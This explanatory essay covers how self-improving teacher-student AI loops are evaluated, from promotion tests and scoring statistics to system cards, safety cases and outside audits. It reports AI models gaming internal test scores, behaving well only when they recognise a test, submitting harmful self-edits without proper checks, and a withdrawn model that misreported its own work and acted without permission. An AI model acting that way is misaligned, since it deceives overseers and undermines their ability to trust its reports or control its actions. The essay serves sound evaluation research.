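DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned entirely from games it played against itself. The best version so far, the teacher, played these games, and a newer version, the student, trained on them. The student then played 400 games against the teacher and replaced it as teacher only if it won more than 55% of them.

The extra five points protect against luck. If two players are equally strong, each game is like a coin toss. The average number of wins in 400 games is 200, with a standard deviation of

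√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

The new player needs at least 221 wins to pass. That is about two standard deviations above the average for an equally strong player, so such a player passes only about 2% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for stronger players.

| True chance of winning a game | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 58% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |

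The test often rejects small improvements. A player that would win 55% of games in the long run fails slightly more often than it passes, though it can train further and try again. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If 50 versions exactly as strong as the current player took the test one after another, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In Go, such a pass does little harm because the promoted player is no weaker than the one it replaces.

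DeepMind dropped the test in its next program, AlphaZero. It updated a single network continually and always used the latest version to play the training games. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other ways, so the match doesn't show that dropping the test helped, but it does show that the test was not essential. The rules of Go determine who wins each game, so a weak version of the network can't make the recorded results wrong, and later training can correct its weaknesses. Pu and colleagues' loops without a test had no such protection, and the students did not recover.

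A player that beats its previous version may have only learned to exploit that opponent's habits, so the win is weak evidence of how it would do against anyone else. Testing it against outside opponents is a better check. For example, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the professional Lee Sedol.

### When the student decides whether to promote itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and asked them to fix their failures in mathematics. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice problems, wrote code to change its weights and ran itself up to 20 times to test the changes. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change itself.

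At first, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. The 9-billion-parameter version submitted one that lowered its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not reveal a drop in accuracy. A test for deciding whether to replace the old student therefore needs to include questions the old student gets right.

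Fan and colleagues later added a check in which the software tests an edit once, before submission, on 256 reserved practice problems that the session can't otherwise read or use. The model then submits the edit or withdraws it. In eight sessions with this check, the 27-billion-weight model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. On 490 held-out problems, the best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4.0 points, and the edit from the first session added only 0.5. That first edit had gained 2.5 points in the check. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests allowed answers of different lengths.

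As Fan and colleagues say, the scores of the model in use only improved over the eight sessions, but the gains did not build on each other because every session started from the original weights. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Since the model compared its edits with the original weights, an edit that gained one point could have replaced one that had gained four. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by testing each new player against the current best.

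### Testing the student alone and on other material

Even a good promotion test may use the same kind of material as the lessons, so a held-out test without the teacher gives a better idea of what the student can do. A student that solves puzzles when the teacher takes over halfway may fail when it works alone, which is why Yang and colleagues tested their students without takeovers. The test should also leave out a tutor's hints or a set of notes if users of the student won't have them.

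Test conditions can greatly affect the result. In one of the sessions without the added check, Fan and colleagues' largest model could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and most of its answers were cut off. It found an edit that helped it stop sooner, which raised its accuracy in the session from 22.4% to 29.6%. On held-out problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, where stopping sooner helps less, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The session's tests also included problems that the model had used to find the edit, which may have inflated the gain measured there.

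Testing a student on other subjects shows whether a change is general. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of a model with random noise, after which the copy solved none of the held-out problems. The original model, guided only by mathematics problems in text form, found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy's accuracy on six collections of questions about images then rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the original model's. The original model had never tested the repair on an image, so it can't have fitted the repair to those questions.

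But the model had also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices, which made the repair less effective. The copy solved 33.0% of the held-out mathematics problems with the whole repair and 55.0% with only the change to the faulty matrix, close to the original model's 58.5%. The model's own tests showed that the repair worked, but they did not separate the useful change from the harmful ones.

Testing the student on other kinds of tasks can also show where it has become worse. When Liang and colleagues' student copied thousands of solutions, it became better at repairing software but slightly worse at command-line tasks, a decline that a test of software repair alone would not have shown.

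None of these tests shows whether a student did well because of good lessons or luck. Two students can start from the same weights, train on the same questions and still finish several points apart, because each learns from the different answers it writes. To separate the effect of the lessons from luck, developers can train several new students on the saved lessons, as Sundaram and colleagues did with SOAR's questions. Suppose scores vary between such students with a standard deviation of four points, about the figure for SOAR on MATH. If one student trains on each of two sets of lessons, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points by chance. With five students per set, the standard deviation of the difference between the average scores falls to about 2.5 points. Adding test questions doesn't remove the variation between students, because it only makes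 each student's score more precise.

### Luck in the test score

The choice of test questions adds luck of its own. If a student's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For a student with 60% accuracy and a test with 500 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A score anywhere from about 56% to 64% would be unsurprising.

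Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If all ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. In this example, that is 3.4 points, so the developer would see about 63.4% for a student whose true accuracy is 60%. The excess would be 1.2 points with two checkpoints and 5.5 with a hundred.

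In practice the errors are rarely independent. Checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. This reduces the excess from picking the highest score, but the shared error remains. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess from choosing among ten checkpoints falls by half, to 1.7 points, which is still larger than many of the improvements researchers report for these loops.

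A developer can't use the same questions to choose a student and to report its score. With 1,000 questions, a developer could use 500 to choose among the checkpoints and test the winner once on the other 500. The second score would still have a standard error of 2.2 points, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high. This works only while the second set has no influence on training. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the lessons and tests again on the same questions, the developer is now using those questions to choose the student too.

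It is better to compare an old student with a new one on the same questions, because then only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the measured gain. If each student answers its own set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so a three-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose instead that both answer the same 500 questions, and that the new student alone is right on 38 and the old one alone is right on 22. The gain is 16/500, or 3.2 points, and its standard error is only about 1.5 points.

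Fan and colleagues use a version of this paired test in which both models answer each problem several times. If *d*ᵢ is the change in the share of right answers to problem *i*, and *d̄* is the average change over *m* problems, the standard error is

√(Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)))

The formula uses the number of problems, not the number of answers. The final test had 490 problems with eight answers each, or 3,920 answers. Treating each answer as a separate question would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for a single model with 60% accuracy. But if the model's eight answers to each problem were either all right or all wrong, seven of them would add no information, and the correct standard error would be about 2.2 points.

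The best edit's gain of 6.6 points comfortably passes this stricter test. Fan and colleagues give a *p*-value below 0.00001, so a gain this large would almost never appear by luck if the edit did nothing. Because this is the largest gain from eight sessions, it may be somewhat too high. But luck remains a very unlikely explanation even after multiplying the *p*-value by eight to account for picking the best of eight results.

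A test can also go wrong if the software changes while it is running. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes an experiment in which an unrequested automatic file migration replaced the weights behind two of the systems during the test. The paper recommends recording which weights produced each response and discarding any run in which they changed. It also proposes a loop that would try simpler changes, such as a new prompt, before changing any weights. The loop would test every candidate on the same questions with the same random seeds, so that a student with edited weights would have to beat the simpler options in a fair comparison.

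### Judges that share the student's mistakes

Good statistics don't correct for a judge's systematic errors. A judge that comes from the same base model as the student may share its misconceptions, and will then accept the mistakes the student is most likely to make.

Suppose a student answers 70% of questions correctly. An unrelated judge that misjudges one answer in ten, right or wrong, would give it a score of 66%. Now suppose a related judge is just as good at recognising right answers but accepts 60% of the student's mistakes. It would give the student

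0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

or 81%. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Training on this judge's scores would also reinforce the shared mistakes.

The most extreme case is a student that grades its own work, as in Pu and colleagues' ungated runs and in R-Zero. By the third round of R-Zero, Gemini judged fewer than half of the pseudo-labels correct. Judges from outside the loop can also disagree with each other, as when GPT-4o judged more of R-Zero's labels correct than Gemini did.

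Large developers face the same problem when they use their own models to assess new ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of Anthropic's safety tests, objects that the judges in the alignment assessment were very similar to the model they judged. It argues that some of the published reassurance goes further than the evidence, not that the model is unsafe. The size of any bias from this test design would have to be measured. A judge from another model family would probably share fewer of the model's mistakes, but it could still share some if both families were trained on much of the same web text.

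### Test questions in the lessons

A test loses its value if its questions appear in the student's training data. Some of Chen and colleagues' research agents deliberately imitated a benchmark in the training data, but this can also happen by accident. A teacher whose own early training included a public test may write similar questions with no record of where they came from.

Even a small leak of test questions can inflate the student's score. If 50 of 500 questions have leaked, and seeing the answers raises the student's accuracy on those 50 from 60% to 95%, its overall score rises by 3.5 percentage points even if it has learned nothing else.

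Developers can search the lessons for test questions before training. Fan and colleagues removed every practice problem that overlapped with several well-known mathematics and science tests. But a search for matching text can miss a test question whose names or numbers have been changed. The proposer in *CompassPlay* learned to produce such near-copies of the theorems it was shown, and a teacher that had memorized a test could likewise put altered copies of its questions into the lessons.

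Test results can influence a student even when no question leaks. For example, Shi and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their internal test score that barely changed their score on the public leaderboard. A developer with only the internal test would have taken the whole gain for real improvement.

### Students that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour have another weakness, which is that the student may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose a student gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of request. If it recognises 80% of the test requests and behaves well on all of those, the measured rate is

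0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02

or 2%. A round of training that only taught it to recognise tests would therefore appear to remove four-fifths of the harmful answers.

A loop could encourage the student to recognise tests if it used test results as a reward or to filter training data, because lessons that made tests easier to recognise would improve the score. Chen and colleagues rejected training data that made their student notice tests more often for this reason. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a model from going further.

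The guidelines also recommend hiding the student's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If a grader penalised a student for writing that it was taking a test, the student might stop writing this, and developers would lose one of their few ways of finding out when it recognises a test.

A test can miss a trait even when the student doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students, for example, mentioned owls only when Qwen's standard system prompt was present. Developers need to test a student with as wide a range of prompts as they expect people to use.

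### What developers check before release

Most students in this literature are never used outside research, so the best evidence about testing before release comes from large developers' ordinary models. The developers' testing methods would apply equally to a student trained in a loop. Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

These documents cover much more than skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, effect on users' wellbeing and behaviour when using software tools, and a broad alignment assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also reports on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. A student trained in a loop could do well on every mathematics test described so far and still fail any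 of these tests.

Developers also have to define what they are testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky work in biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, so it can't show what the model would do without them.

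Developers sometimes rely partly on tests of an earlier model. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic didn't write a new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it was no more capable than a model the company had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, but adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. That finding matters for a student trained by another model, because the student can be weaker than its predecessor in every subject and still have picked up a harmful trait from its teacher.

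Safety tests can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. This was a large-scale promotion test, and the new model failed because it was worse than the current one in ways unrelated to skill.

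After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal group of company leaders recommend safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All of these people work for or govern the company that wants to release the model.

### Safety cases

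System cards mostly report test results, while a safety case uses such results to argue for a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. For a student trained in a teacher-student loop, the argument might be that its lessons were sound, that its tests were independent of its teacher and that the people using it could stop it if it misbehaved. Each claim would need its own evidence, and critics could challenge any of them.

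OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply to training and not to release. The two are hard to separate in a loop where the student may become the next teacher.

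*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article by 卜 about OpenAI's guidelines, describes how the review would work. The team responsible for a training run would write the safety case. Another employee would then write a dissenting report that looked for weaknesses in it, and the team would have to reply. Several senior leaders would review the result, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone found a new problem that undermined the argument, such as a security flaw.

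One of the proposals applies directly to teacher-student loops. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, so that they can undo its influence. Its examples are generating data and grading, which are the jobs of a teacher and a judge. If a teacher failed a safety test in its tenth week, a record of those uses would show which students had already learned from it.

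In September, OpenAI had only begun to put these guidelines into practice. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. According to the document, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The document says only that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" look at these decisions. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its procedures, and they don't show how often a review has changed a decision.

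### What outsiders can check

Outside organisations have started to get more access to AI companies' systems. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The agreement excludes some subjects, including the design of the models. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, so the public can't see everything the researchers found.

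Anthropic prepared a separate report for Claude Opus 4.6 on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets. An internal team could read them, and Anthropic said that some outside reviewers would too. A promise of access is weaker evidence than a published review, but it gives someone outside the company a chance to disagree.

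Other claims remain uncheckable for now. In December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported, partly from an article by TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted developers to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI proposed to define these levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

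perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every one of them a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, and better predictions would give a lower figure. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models, but they came from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Perplexity would also be a poor way to track most of the students described here. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning often improves this kind of reasoning, so a student could become much better at solving problems without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests.

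Fan and colleagues' results have had limited scrutiny. Their paper is a preprint, and all their experiments used one family of models. In late November, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article produced by an automated newsroom, reported finding no independent replication.

Fan and colleagues end by proposing that every new version a model makes of itself should be tested for safety as well as skill, and "confirmed by a person before it is used". *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* describes a plan for a similar rule, under which the loop runs automatically up to the final gate and a person then decides. Neither paper tests how well such a rule works. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model made the decision itself, and the tests measured only its accuracy and whether it finished its answers.

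A person can approve a change most easily when it is easy to read. Fan and colleagues' best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type. A reviewer could understand this edit in a minute and reverse it just as quickly, but would need the tests to learn that accuracy would rise by 6.6 points and whether the model had become less honest.
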